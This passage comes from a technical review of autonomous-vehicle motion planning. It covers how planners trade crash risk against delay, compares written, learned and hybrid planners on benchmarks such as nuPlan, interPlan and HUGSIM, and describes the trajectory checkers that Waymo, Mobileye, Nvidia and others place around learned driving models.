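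The Munich planner adds risks together, so many small risks can outweigh one large one. Evans and colleagues don't allow adding claims together this way. They use their method only when every available action would harm someone or break a traffic rule, and leave ordinary driving to another planner. Their method therefore can't determine how much delay a small risk justifies. They acknowledge that ranking people by age conflicts with German ethics guidelines, and suggest that broad categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian" might be acceptable.

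### Ten seconds and four in a billion

In ordinary driving, a planner with a cost function must weigh harm against delay. In the Munich simulations, the weight on risk relative to the weight on speed set this balance. Geisslinger found a workable ratio by experiment and kept it fixed throughout. The survey determined how to divide risk between people, but not how much risk to accept for a quicker journey.

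Companies have also chosen such numbers. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), by Noah Goodall, describes a Google patent in which a car stuck behind a truck may change lanes to see the traffic light. In the patent's example, the penalty for being hit by an oncoming vehicle is 20,000, which is 400 times the penalty of 50 for interfering with a planned right turn.

Governments publish exchange rates of this kind for judging roads and regulations. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) puts the value of a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars for 2025. This figure is scaled up from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, and is not the price of a particular person's life. If a million people would each pay 14.20 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent one expected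 death.

USDOT derives the value of travel time from hourly income. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists a federal figure of 21.80 dollars an hour for local personal travel. At a round 20 dollars an hour, ten seconds of one passenger's time is worth about 6 cents. The fatality probability of equal value is

$$p = \frac{20 \times 10/3600}{14{,}200{,}000} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-9}$$

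or about four in a billion. By Mobileye's figure of one death per million hours of human driving, this is the risk from about 14 seconds on the road. At this rate, preventing one expected death justifies 710,000 hours of delay, or about 81 years.

The planner can't use this figure directly to choose between two trajectories. In the scooter example, its strictest limit for a serious injury was one in ten million, which is 25 times larger. Estimates that small come from the far edge of a predicted bell curve, where the network's errors could easily exceed the risk itself. The calculation is more useful for fixed settings, such as how long a car should wait before overtaking. A developer can test those over millions of miles and compare the total delay with the injuries.

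### Should anyone price risk this way?

The passenger gains the ten seconds, but a pedestrian may bear the risk. The official value of life comes from what people will pay for their own safety, so it doesn't justify endangering someone else to save time. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a common rate could benefit everyone, though this argument is less convincing for people who never ride in the cars. Multiplying the value of the time saved by the number of passengers would also let a car carrying four people impose four times the risk on a cyclist to save the same ten seconds. A developer can prevent this by using one fixed value per car, based on a national average rather than the passengers' own incomes.

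*The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (Tingvall and Lie) discusses an alternative in which society sets a risk level in advance, so that safety becomes a boundary condition of the road system instead of one factor in a cost-benefit calculation. The Munich limit follows the same logic. Someone must still choose the level, and probably has to consider mobility, but they can choose it once and in public. Wongpiromsarn likewise presents explicit thresholds as a way to explain a planner's decisions to regulators.

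Uncertain harm estimates are another difficulty. Gerdes and Thornton doubted that a car could compute injuries at all, and Evans and colleagues concede that it won't know an occupant's posture or how well another vehicle will withstand a crash. Geisslinger replies that the model needs only general physical relationships, such as greater harm at higher speed. These are often enough to rank two trajectories by harm, but not to weigh harm against delay, because if the harm estimate is ten times too low, the car will accept ten times too much risk for each second saved.

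### Learning the rate from drivers or surveys

A developer could instead infer the exchange rate from recorded driving with inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred rate would then reflect the drivers' hurry and bad habits. Evans and colleagues warn that human behaviour reflects prejudice, ignorance and selfishness, so it is poor moral training data. Recorded driving is also ambiguous. A driver who passes a cyclist at half a metre may have accepted the risk or not noticed it, and the inferred exchange rate would be the same in both cases.

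But people are used to human driving, and a car that behaves very differently may confuse them. Training only on careful drivers would remove some bad habits, but someone would have to define "careful". It is safer to rely on recorded driving for choices such as how gently to slow down, when the trajectories being compared already satisfy a written safety limit.

Geisslinger surveyed people directly and received 247 usable responses, mostly from men and mostly from Germany, with people in their twenties the largest age group. Respondents answered nine questions about how to divide harm between two strangers, without knowing which of the two they might be. For 81% of respondents, some combination of weights for total risk, equality and the worst-off fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% of sets of random answers. But the preferred weights varied widely, and Geisslinger calls the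 averages a compromise rather than a consensus.

In another German survey, respondents positioned an automated car between two other vehicles. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* explains that any collision would kill everyone involved, and that driving in the middle gave the lowest total risk of an accident. Krügel reports that people's choices differed significantly from those that would simply avoid collisions, and that they would accept some risk to themselves to protect others. Respondents faced no real risk when they said so, and Geisslinger cites other research in which people preferred to ride in cars that put their own safety first. Neither German survey asked how long a passenger should wait to spare a cyclist a small risk, so neither shows how much delay a given reduction in harm would justify.

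## Simulator tests of written, learned and mixed planners

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the Munich planner only with other versions of itself, none of which were learned planners. Shared benchmarks allow wider comparisons. The best known for planning is nuPlan, which has 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities. Researchers have used it to test hand-written, learned and mixed planners on the same scenes.

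### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan has three tests. In the open-loop test, the planner only has to predict what the recorded human driver did next. In the two closed-loop tests, it drives a simulated car for about 15 seconds. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does (the non-reactive test) or adjust their speed to whatever is in front of them (the reactive test).

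nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies two parts. The first is a set of pass/fail conditions, such as not causing a collision, staying within the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress. The second is a weighted average of scores for distance travelled along the route, time left before a possible collision, keeping to the speed limit and comfort. Causing a crash can therefore reduce the score for a scene to zero, however smooth the ride was.

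Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a simpler formula of the same kind for their own benchmark, BehaviorBench:

$$\text{score} = (1-C)(1-O)\,G \times (0.2\,S_{comfort} + 0.5\,S_{lane} + 0.3\,S_{centre})$$

$C$ is 1 if the car causes a collision, $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its goal. The other terms measure comfort, alignment with the lane and how well the car keeps to the middle. A car that gets 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 on these three and reaches its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road scores 0.79. If it causes a collision on the way, it scores 0.

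The pass/fail conditions work like hard constraints within one scene but not across scenes, because the final score is an average. nuPlan's most widely used test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes, so one extra crash lowers a planner's final score by at most 0.09 points out of 100. Slightly smoother driving in all the other scenes can make up for that, so the number of collisions matters as well as the score.

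### PDM-Closed, a planner written by hand

PDM-Closed has no learned parts. As Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe it, the planner works in five steps:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination, and uses their centre line as its path.
2. It makes 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three paths: the centre line and a line one metre to either side.
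3. It forecasts where other road users will go by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
4. It simulates how the car would move if it tried to follow each proposal.
5. It scores the simulated drives on traffic rules, progress and comfort, and chooses the best. If it expects a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

The speed along each proposal comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following traffic:

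$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{k} - (g_0/g)^2\big)$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ the current speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $g$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $g_0$ the desired gap. The exponent $k$ sets how sharply the car eases off as it nears its target speed. On an empty road at half the target speed, with $k = 4$, the car accelerates at 94% of its maximum. When the gap shrinks to $g_0$, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating or brakes.

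*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that IDM alone scored 76 to 77 in the closed-loop tests and PDM-Closed 92 to 93. An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned model to PDM-Closed, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The learned model mainly helped with the open-loop test, where PDM-Closed scored only 42. In closed-loop driving, PDM-Hybrid does no better than PDM-Closed. The next three teams in the challenge all started from learned planners and added an optimiser, a collision check or a game-theoretic step. The organisers concluded in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that learned planners needed such extra processing to drive in closed loop. The 2023 results supported this, but learned planners have improved since.

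PDM-Closed can only choose from its 15 proposals, and none of them changes lanes. On the road with the double yellow line, moving one metre left of the lane's centre would leave the cyclist a 0.75 m gap. Changing the scoring formula would not make PDM-Closed pass the cyclist with a 1.5 m gap, because it never proposes that trajectory.

### Rules in the training reward

An engineer can add a written rule to a learned planner as part of its training reward, as a prior, as a scorer of its proposals, as a filter on its output, or as a switch that determines when the planner drives.

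The self-driving company Nuro used the training reward in a system that Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) describe in *CIMRL*. A model trained by imitation proposes several trajectories. Reinforcement learning in a simulator then trains two more models to judge them. One estimates the future reward, such as progress, and the other estimates the future risk:

$$Q_{risk}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

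$C$ is the cost of harmful events, such as a collision, at step $t$. The planner considers only trajectories whose estimated risk is below a fixed threshold and favours those with the highest expected reward. If no trajectory is below the threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimise risk takes over.

The threshold works like a hard constraint on a quantity the model has learned to estimate. People specify which events count as harmful, and the model learns which situations lead to them. In an unfamiliar scene, the estimate may be too low, and then the threshold will let a dangerous trajectory through.

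In simulation, CIMRL collided much less often than the imitation model that supplied its proposals, though it left the road slightly more often. Booher and colleagues attribute the road departures to the imitation model's design. Nuro has also driven a car with CIMRL on real roads, but it describes too few examples to measure safety.

Distelzweig and colleagues show how much a learned planner's driving depends on what its reward includes. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, to train a planner whose reward covered only collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. On Val14, the planner scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, which the reward left out, compared with 95 for PDM-Closed. It also scored lower on avoiding collisions (91 against 98), although the reward covered them. The planner had trained in traffic made up of copies of itself, where it hardly ever caused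 a collision. In IDM traffic its collision rate was about ten times higher, and more training didn't reduce it.

### Rules as a prior

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) takes its prior, meaning what the model assumes before it looks at the data, from a written planner with seven ranked rules, the first of which is to avoid collisions. The written planner spreads a fixed number of votes over a set of candidate trajectories. A network then adds votes based on what human drivers did in similar scenes. It adds many votes in familiar scenes and only a few in unfamiliar ones.

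Suppose the written planner gives 80 votes to trajectory A and 20 to B. In a familiar scene, where there is plenty of data, the network adds 200 to A and 700 to B, so B wins by 720 to 280. In an unfamiliar scene, where there is little data, it adds only 5 and 25, so the written planner's preference holds and A wins by 85 to 45.

Patrikar and colleagues trained the network in one city and tested it there and in another. The table shows the percentage of plans that led to a collision:

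| Trained in | Tested in | Learned planner | Written planner | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Boston | Singapore | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

RuleFuser had the fewest collisions in every row. In unfamiliar cities, it improved on the learned planner's safety score, which also covers leaving the road, by an average of 38% (58% in Singapore and 19% in Boston).

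In Boston, the written planner collided more often than the learned one, even when the learned one had trained only in Singapore. Patrikar and colleagues traced this to the written planner's assumption that other vehicles keep a constant speed. In one example, the car moved off too slowly and the vehicle behind ran into it. But these were open-loop tests, which compared three-second plans with recorded traffic, so the vehicle behind couldn't brake in response, though a driver on the road probably would have.

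A prior is also weaker than a constraint, because enough data can override any rule. RuleFuser is therefore most likely to copy drivers' bad habits in the scenes most like its training data.

### Rules that score learned proposals

PDM-Closed fails when none of its 15 proposals is good. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds proposals from a diffusion model, which learns to generate trajectories that resemble recorded driving. The written formula from PDM-Closed scores both sets of proposals, and further rules compare the best scores and select which planner drives.

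They tested the system on interPlan, a set of difficult scenes built on nuPlan:

| Scenes | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-ES (learned) | SAH-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Accident zone | 0 | 51 | 44 |
| Overtaking | 9 | 52 | 78 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 48 | 13 | 47 |
| All of interPlan | 42 | 57 | 64 |
| Val14, reactive | 92 | 92 | 90 |

When Fan and colleagues used the learned planner throughout, it scored 62 on interPlan. Switching between planners added only two points, so most of the improvement over PDM-Closed came from the learned proposals.

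Plain IDM had the best score for jaywalkers, 66, but scored zero in the construction, accident and overtaking scenes. It adjusts its speed but stays in its lane, which works for pedestrians but can't get it around an obstacle. This difference isn't visible in a single average. Results on interPlan also tend to differ by multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which suggests about 80 scenes, or ten of each type, so a gap of one or two points between planners means little.

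### Rules as a filter with a fallback

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues placed around an end-to-end model could stop the car but not find another way forward. *Mosaic* has a second planner for that purpose. PDM-Closed and a planner with a learned core, FlowDrive*, each propose a trajectory. A written check rejects any proposal it predicts will cause a collision, and a written formula scores the rest. If the check rejects both proposals, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

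Le Large and colleagues counted the collisions that each arrangement caused in the 1,118 reactive scenes of Val14:

| Arrangement | Collisions | Share of time steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, with the check | 14 | 0.08% |
| FlowDrive* only, with the check | 18 | 0.29% |
| PDM-Closed only, with the check | 17 | 0.30% |
| Both planners, without the check | 35 | none |

Each planner caused 20 collisions in its original form, and combining the two reduced this to 14. *Mosaic* describes the drop as a 30% reduction, but a difference of six collisions is too small to give a reliable percentage. Having a second planner ready also made emergency stops rarer, because the two seldom failed at the same moment.

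Removing the check more than doubled the collisions, even though the scoring formula also penalises them. The formula multiplies the score by 1 minus the share of the car that overlaps the other object, so a trajectory with a 5% overlap keeps 95% of its score, and a small gain in progress could make up for the loss. The check rejects such a trajectory outright.

### Rules as a switch between planners

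Distelzweig and colleagues propose a system in which PDM-Closed drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals scores above zero. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the planner trained with PPO takes over. The system simulates that planner's preferred actions for one second, scores them with the BehaviorBench formula, then chooses one.

Mosaic brakes when every proposal fails, while this system uses a learned planner to search for another option. Braking is safer if the danger is ahead and there is room to stop, but it doesn't help a car already stopped behind a blocked lane.

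| Test | PDM-Closed | PPO | PDM-Closed + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 interactive scenes, IDM traffic | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| 1,000 interactive scenes, mixed driving styles | 24.6 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| 1,000 interactive scenes, copies of PPO | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| 1,000 random scenes, IDM traffic | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Val14 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| interPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |

The learned planner scored nearly twice as high as PDM-Closed in the interactive scenes but far lower on Val14. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that Val14 is too easy, since following the lane and checking for collisions is almost enough to solve it. But their method of selecting interactive scenes favours those where the car must turn or change lanes, and PDM-Closed can't change lanes. The combination was best in five of the six rows and a close second in the other. On interPlan, it scored 97.5 for avoiding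 collisions, compared with 91.3 for PDM-Closed and 90.0 for the learned planner.

### Pedestrians who step into the road

Most of these tests mainly involve vehicles, but *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) uses nine types of scene in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. These types come from a German study of real accidents, and the benchmark varies the pedestrian's speed and distance to make about 23,000 scenes.

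HyPlan combines rules and learning differently from the five methods above. Its core is an explicit planner that searches through possible futures, like the one Thornton used for her crosswalk. A learned model estimates how well each future will turn out, and the planner stops searching early when the model is confident. The planner and the model use the same reward, which heavily penalizes collisions and near misses.

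| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only (NavPPO) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| Search only (IS-DESPOTp) | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan was the safest of the seven planners compared and also the slowest to reach the goal. It took 7.2 seconds longer per scene than the learned planner, and its crash rate was 2.3 percentage points lower, which works out to about five minutes of delay for each crash avoided. By any official rate for valuing travel time and crashes, avoiding a crash is worth far more than five minutes. However, every scene in this benchmark is dangerous, and a car that was equally cautious in ordinary traffic would lose far more time for each crash it avoided.

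Every planner crashed in at least 12% of the scenes, even though Pfaffmann and colleagues assumed that the sensors had no noise. Some pedestrians may have appeared too late for any planner to stop.

### Changing the planner and keeping the perception

When an end-to-end model crashes, the fault may lie in its perception or its planning. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) separates the two by changing only the planner. It combines four textbook methods for finding a path with four for choosing the car's movement along it, which gives sixteen written planners.

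He first ran them on nuPlan, which supplies the true positions of other road users. On Test14-hard, a difficult set of nuPlan scenes, the best one scored 79.3 with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed scored 76.1 on the same set according to the abstract, but 75.2 according to the results table. The comparison is biased against PDM-Closed because researchers built the set from scenes that it handles poorly. On Val14, the same textbook planner scored about two points lower than PDM-Closed.

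The more revealing test used HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as photorealistic images and adds other cars. *Look* kept the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model, and replaced its learned planner with each of the sixteen planners in turn. The best planner raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a path that the car can physically follow, then optimises a cost function along it.

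Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The sixteen averaged 33.5, so a written planner chosen at random would have made little difference on average. But the best planner's gain of 9.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4, is too large to be luck, and a second planner gained 9.0.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused those crashes. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the results in Look don't show whether perception or planning was at fault.

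The written planner did best against stationary and oncoming cars. It hit 13 of the 80 stationary cars, while UniAD's planner hit 31. It did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that suddenly steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the turn. Caution explains only part of the improvement. The written planner usually started more slowly, but the improvement was largest in scenes where both planners drove at about the same speed.

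HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that steers around obstacles. On a road with a double yellow line, a car would not be allowed to use that lane to pass them.

### Learned planners that beat the written ones

UniAD dates from 2023, and stronger learned models now exist. On the same 436 HUGSIM scenes, the learned model WA-JEPA averaged 44.9, about three points more than Look's best planner. It scored higher in the easy, medium and extreme scenes but lower in the hard ones.

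On nuPlan's Val14 test with reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.0 for Mosaic. GIGAFLOW was trained by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of itself, without any of nuPlan's recorded driving. Its training varied the reward weights so that the copies drove in different styles. This approach avoids some of the overfitting that Distelzweig and colleagues found in their own planner, but training took ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

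These results show that a learned planner can score well without written rules, but not that it has learned a limit it will never break. GIGAFLOW's score of 93.8 is an average, like the others, so a planner can reach it while still causing some collisions.

### Short tests and familiar scoring formulas

Val14's 1,118 scenes contain only about 4.6 hours of driving (166,806 steps of a tenth of a second). By Mobileye's figure, human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving, which is more than 200,000 times the length of Val14. The benchmark can therefore show that a planner crashes often, but not whether it is as safe as a human driver. Adding difficult scenes tests a planner only on the dangers that someone thought to include.

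Pedestrians are also less realistic than the traffic. In BehaviorBench's own simulator, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, so a person who crossed in the recording will cross even if the car is about to hit them. HUGSIM adds only cars. Neither simulator can test whether braking early leads a pedestrian to go first, which Amann and colleagues studied. BehaviorBench's simulator also doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

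Giving a planner the true positions of other road users helps written rules in particular, because the planner never misses a rule's triggering condition by failing to detect someone. Look's experiment is valuable because his written planners had to run on UniAD's output, including its mistakes, but he tested them with only one perception system and no pedestrians.

The scoring formulas also favour some planners. PDM-Closed chooses among its proposals with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own, and SAH-Drive uses the same one. Mosaic's formula is also modelled on nuPlan's, and the combination of PDM-Closed and PPO uses the BehaviorBench formula to choose its fallback actions. Planners trained to imitate people lack this advantage. Look's planners use their own cost functions, though he tuned the weights against nuPlan's official score on 84 training scenes. He did no further tuning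 for HUGSIM.

When Le Large and colleagues replayed the recorded trajectories of human drivers in the non-reactive test, the humans scored 93.5 and Mosaic scored 95.5. This is weak evidence that Mosaic drives better than they do, because it selects trajectories with a formula close to the one that nuPlan uses to score them, while the humans were not driving to maximize that score.

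## Waymo's trajectory checker and the designs of other companies

Like *Mosaic*, Waymo checks proposed trajectories before its robotaxis follow them. By the company's own count, these robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo outlines the design in two blog posts, from December 2025 and August 2026.

### From sensors to a checked trajectory

In the December post, Waymo describes a large model with two encoders, networks that turn raw data into a form the rest of the system can use. The Sensor Fusion Encoder reacts quickly and combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The other encoder, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane past it may be clear, but the vision-language model can prompt the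 car to turn round or take another route.

Both encoders feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates trajectories for the car. The full model is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it. In the car, a separate validation layer checks the smaller model's trajectories.

A written check depends on the model's explicit list of objects and lanes. To check that a car leaves a cyclist 1.5 m, for example, software has to calculate the distance between the cyclist and the car's near side at each moment of the trajectory, which requires both positions in metres. The model's embeddings, its unreadable internal codes, may well contain the cyclist's position, but a written formula can't extract it.

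### What "rule" means in an AI-based checker

Waymo's August post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, calls the validation layer a separate, "AI-based" safety system. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to check every trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

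The checker can test a trajectory against physical limits without a learned model. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 14 m to stop, so the checker can reject a trajectory that stops in 10 m. To apply a law about yielding to pedestrians, however, it has to estimate whether someone is about to cross.

Waymo doesn't specify what the learned part of its checker does. It could recognise that a rule applies or predict what other people will do, and a person would still write the rule itself. It could also be a network trained to tell acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones. The rule would then exist only in what the network had learned, so an engineer couldn't look up why the checker had rejected a trajectory.

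"Hard" may therefore mean only that the car doesn't follow a rejected trajectory, however much time it would save. The decision to reject could still depend on a learned probability and a threshold, as in Nuro's CIMRL. This would be an unusual combination of an absolute limit and a learned judgement about when a trajectory has crossed it. Engineers can prove that a written formula rejects every trajectory beyond the limit, but they can only test a learned judgement on examples.

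### Shared inputs and shared mistakes

According to the December post, the World Decoder produces both trajectories and signals for validating them. Waymo doesn't explain what these signals are or how much the checker relies on them. The August post calls the checker independent, which it could be if it also has other sources of information.

A checker that relies on the same list of detected objects as the planner can catch bad decisions but not missed objects. Suppose the decoder generates a trajectory that would hit a pedestrian. The checker can reject it if the system has detected the pedestrian, but will approve it if the system has missed them. This may be one reason most of UniAD's crashes persisted when Look kept UniAD's perception and gave it a better planner.

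Mobileye has published a calculation of the benefit of using independent systems. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a three-system design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system proposes an answer, such as where the lane runs. The guardian checks whether it is valid, and if it isn't, the car uses the fallback system's answer. For a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, the car could follow the majority of the three systems, but when locating a lane, they may give three different answers, leaving no majority.

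If each system fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and the failures are independent, the car ends up with a wrong answer in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: $\varepsilon^2$.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$.

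The total is about $3\varepsilon^2$. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails about three times in a million hours. If the guardian shares some of the primary's perception and accepts a tenth of its mistakes, the first case alone happens once in 10,000 hours, more than 30 times the previous total. A guardian that shares all of the primary's mistakes doesn't prevent any of them.

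In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed for shared mistakes by bounding the failure probability of three subsystems by $3cp^2$, where $p$ is the probability that one fails and $c$ measures how strongly the failures are correlated. If failures are independent, $c$ is 1. The formula lets a company test each subsystem separately, with far less driving than it would need to test the combination. But the company also needs evidence that $c$ is small, which has to come from joint failures, and those are rare.

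*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a design that separates the two sides further. It has several different AI perception models, a voting component that compares their outputs, and a second perception path that uses no AI. A switch moves the car from one path to the other. The second path wouldn't repeat errors that the AI models learned from their training data, though rain or glare could still affect both paths if they use the same sensors.

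### What a false rejection costs

A checker can also reject a safe trajectory, for instance because it detects an object that isn't there. Suppose that a planner produces ten trajectories a second and the checker wrongly rejects one in a million. That is one false rejection every 28 hours of driving, or about 360 a day for 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours. Many would pass unnoticed if the checker accepted the next trajectory a tenth of a second later. An engineer could require three rejections in a row before the car reacts, but a car moving at 10 m/s would then travel about 3 m before reacting to a real danger.

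*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a similar trade-off. Its planner always keeps a fallback available and switches to it when perception errors exceed a tolerance that the designer sets. A larger tolerance makes the planner more cautious, because it must always allow for larger errors, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

The choice of fallback also affects how hard a car brakes and whether it can keep driving. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated faults in automated cars with several backup arrangements. The RSS-based system braked at 8 m/s² when it intervened, and it couldn't continue in the tests where an object stayed in front of the car. A version with three parallel driving channels stayed available more often and needed to brake that hard in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s.

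A checker doesn't always make the ride rougher. In the simulations for *SafetyNet* (2021), a rule-based fallback layer around a learned planner reduced collisions by 95% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The layer mainly intervened when the learned trajectory went outside the drivable area, hit a stationary obstacle or the predicted position of a road user, left too small a gap, or steered too jerkily.

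No company discussed here appears to publish how often its checker intervenes on the road or how many of those interventions were unnecessary. Waymo also doesn't explain in its posts what the car does after the checker rejects a trajectory. Waymo claims a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole system, so readers can't tell from it how much the checker contributes.

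### Mobileye: learned priorities inside written limits

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, with at least one AI model for each. It uses RSS for safety principles that, in Mobileye's view, "don't need to be learned". One of Mobileye's networks can also issue control commands directly from sensor data, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz treat its commands only as an extra, less reliable component.

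Mobileye is also developing a learned layer that can change the planner's priorities. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports how Shashua described it to investors. Near a school at pick-up time, for example, the layer might recognise the situation and make the car drive more conservatively, avoid overtaking or yield more readily. It doesn't steer or brake, and the planner still computes trajectories in real time. Mobileye trains the layer in simulations with many interacting road users, and Shashua claims that the company can run a billion hours of them overnight.

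In this design, a slower model learns how cautious to be in a given setting, and a faster layer handles immediate safety. If the slower model fails to recognise a school, the car will not take extra care there, but it should still keep its normal safe distances.

### Nvidia: three accounts of the last word

The chipmaker Nvidia supplies driving software to carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz for its CLA model. According to Nvidia, an end-to-end model handles the core driving while a conventional safety stack, a separate set of driving software, runs in parallel. The stack has its own perception and planning, according to Nvidia's product page. If the two do perceive the road separately, the stack can catch some objects that the model misses.

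Nvidia's executives have described how the car chooses between the two in three ways:

- Ali Kani told the technology writer Ksenia Se that the conventional stack blocks actions that break a rule. For example, the model may see a gap in traffic and propose turning right at a red light where this is illegal.
- Jensen Huang described an evaluator that returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low, as reported in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*.
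- Sarah Tariq described a car that picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).

These may be parts of one design, but each would behave differently on its own. Blocking an illegal turn works even when the model is confident and wrong, whereas a switch that depends on low confidence may not react. If the car scores paths on safety and comfort together, it could choose a slightly less safe path because it is much more comfortable. The closest thing to a published intervention rate is Tariq's "usually", which comes from a second-hand report of a demonstration.

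Se noticed some unnecessary braking and hesitation during a ride in San Francisco, though a passenger can't tell which stack caused them. The CLA's driver must supervise the system and take over when necessary. RoboHorizon reports that both stacks run on one chip, so a failure of that chip could disable both. Se says the planned design for cars without a responsible driver has two computers, more cameras and radars, and a lidar.

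### Motional, Tesla and Wayve

The robotaxi company Motional, which grew out of nuTonomy, has moved away from hand-written planning. *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025) describes a network that encodes the scene and proposes a small, varied set of trajectories. A conventional optimiser adds more, and a learned ranker chooses among them by safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving. Traffic rules enter training through the reinforcement learning rewards. In nuTonomy's rulebooks, no gain in comfort could outweigh a breach of a safety rule. Hu's ranker doesn't guarantee this, because it combines safety and comfort in one objective. Hu doesn't mention a separate checker.

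Tesla relies on a single network that turns camera images and other sensor data into driving actions. Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy, quoted by Teslarati, describes perception, prediction and planning as one continuously trained network. He does not say in that description whether a written check can overrule the network.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups the British company Wayve with Tesla and describes both as using networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' summary doesn't explain what limits, if any, Wayve places around its network.

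| Company | Learned | Written | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Perception, prediction, trajectories and at least part of the checker | Physical limits and traffic laws, in an unspecified form | Validation layer |
| Mobileye | Perception and driving policy | RSS formulas | RSS, for safe distances |
| Nvidia | End-to-end model | Rules in the conventional stack | Conventional stack or an evaluator, depending on the account |
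| Motional (2025) | Scene encoder, trajectory generator and ranker | Training rewards and an optimiser | Learned ranker |
| Tesla | One network from sensors to actions | Unclear | Apparently the network |
| Wayve | One network, according to Axios | Unclear | Unclear |

### The case for end-to-end learning

Hu argues that modular systems lose information between modules, and that a small perception error can grow as it moves through prediction and planning. Hu also argues that as engineers add rules for new places and situations, the rules conflict unexpectedly and become harder to debug.

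Elluswamy adds that human values are very hard to write down. His post, reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* on the personal blog qwagrox, gives the example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the car has enough visibility to confirm that it is clear. A written cost function would need terms for puddles and visibility, and someone would have to weigh them against crossing the line. A network trained on human driving can learn the trade-off from drivers who faced similar choices.

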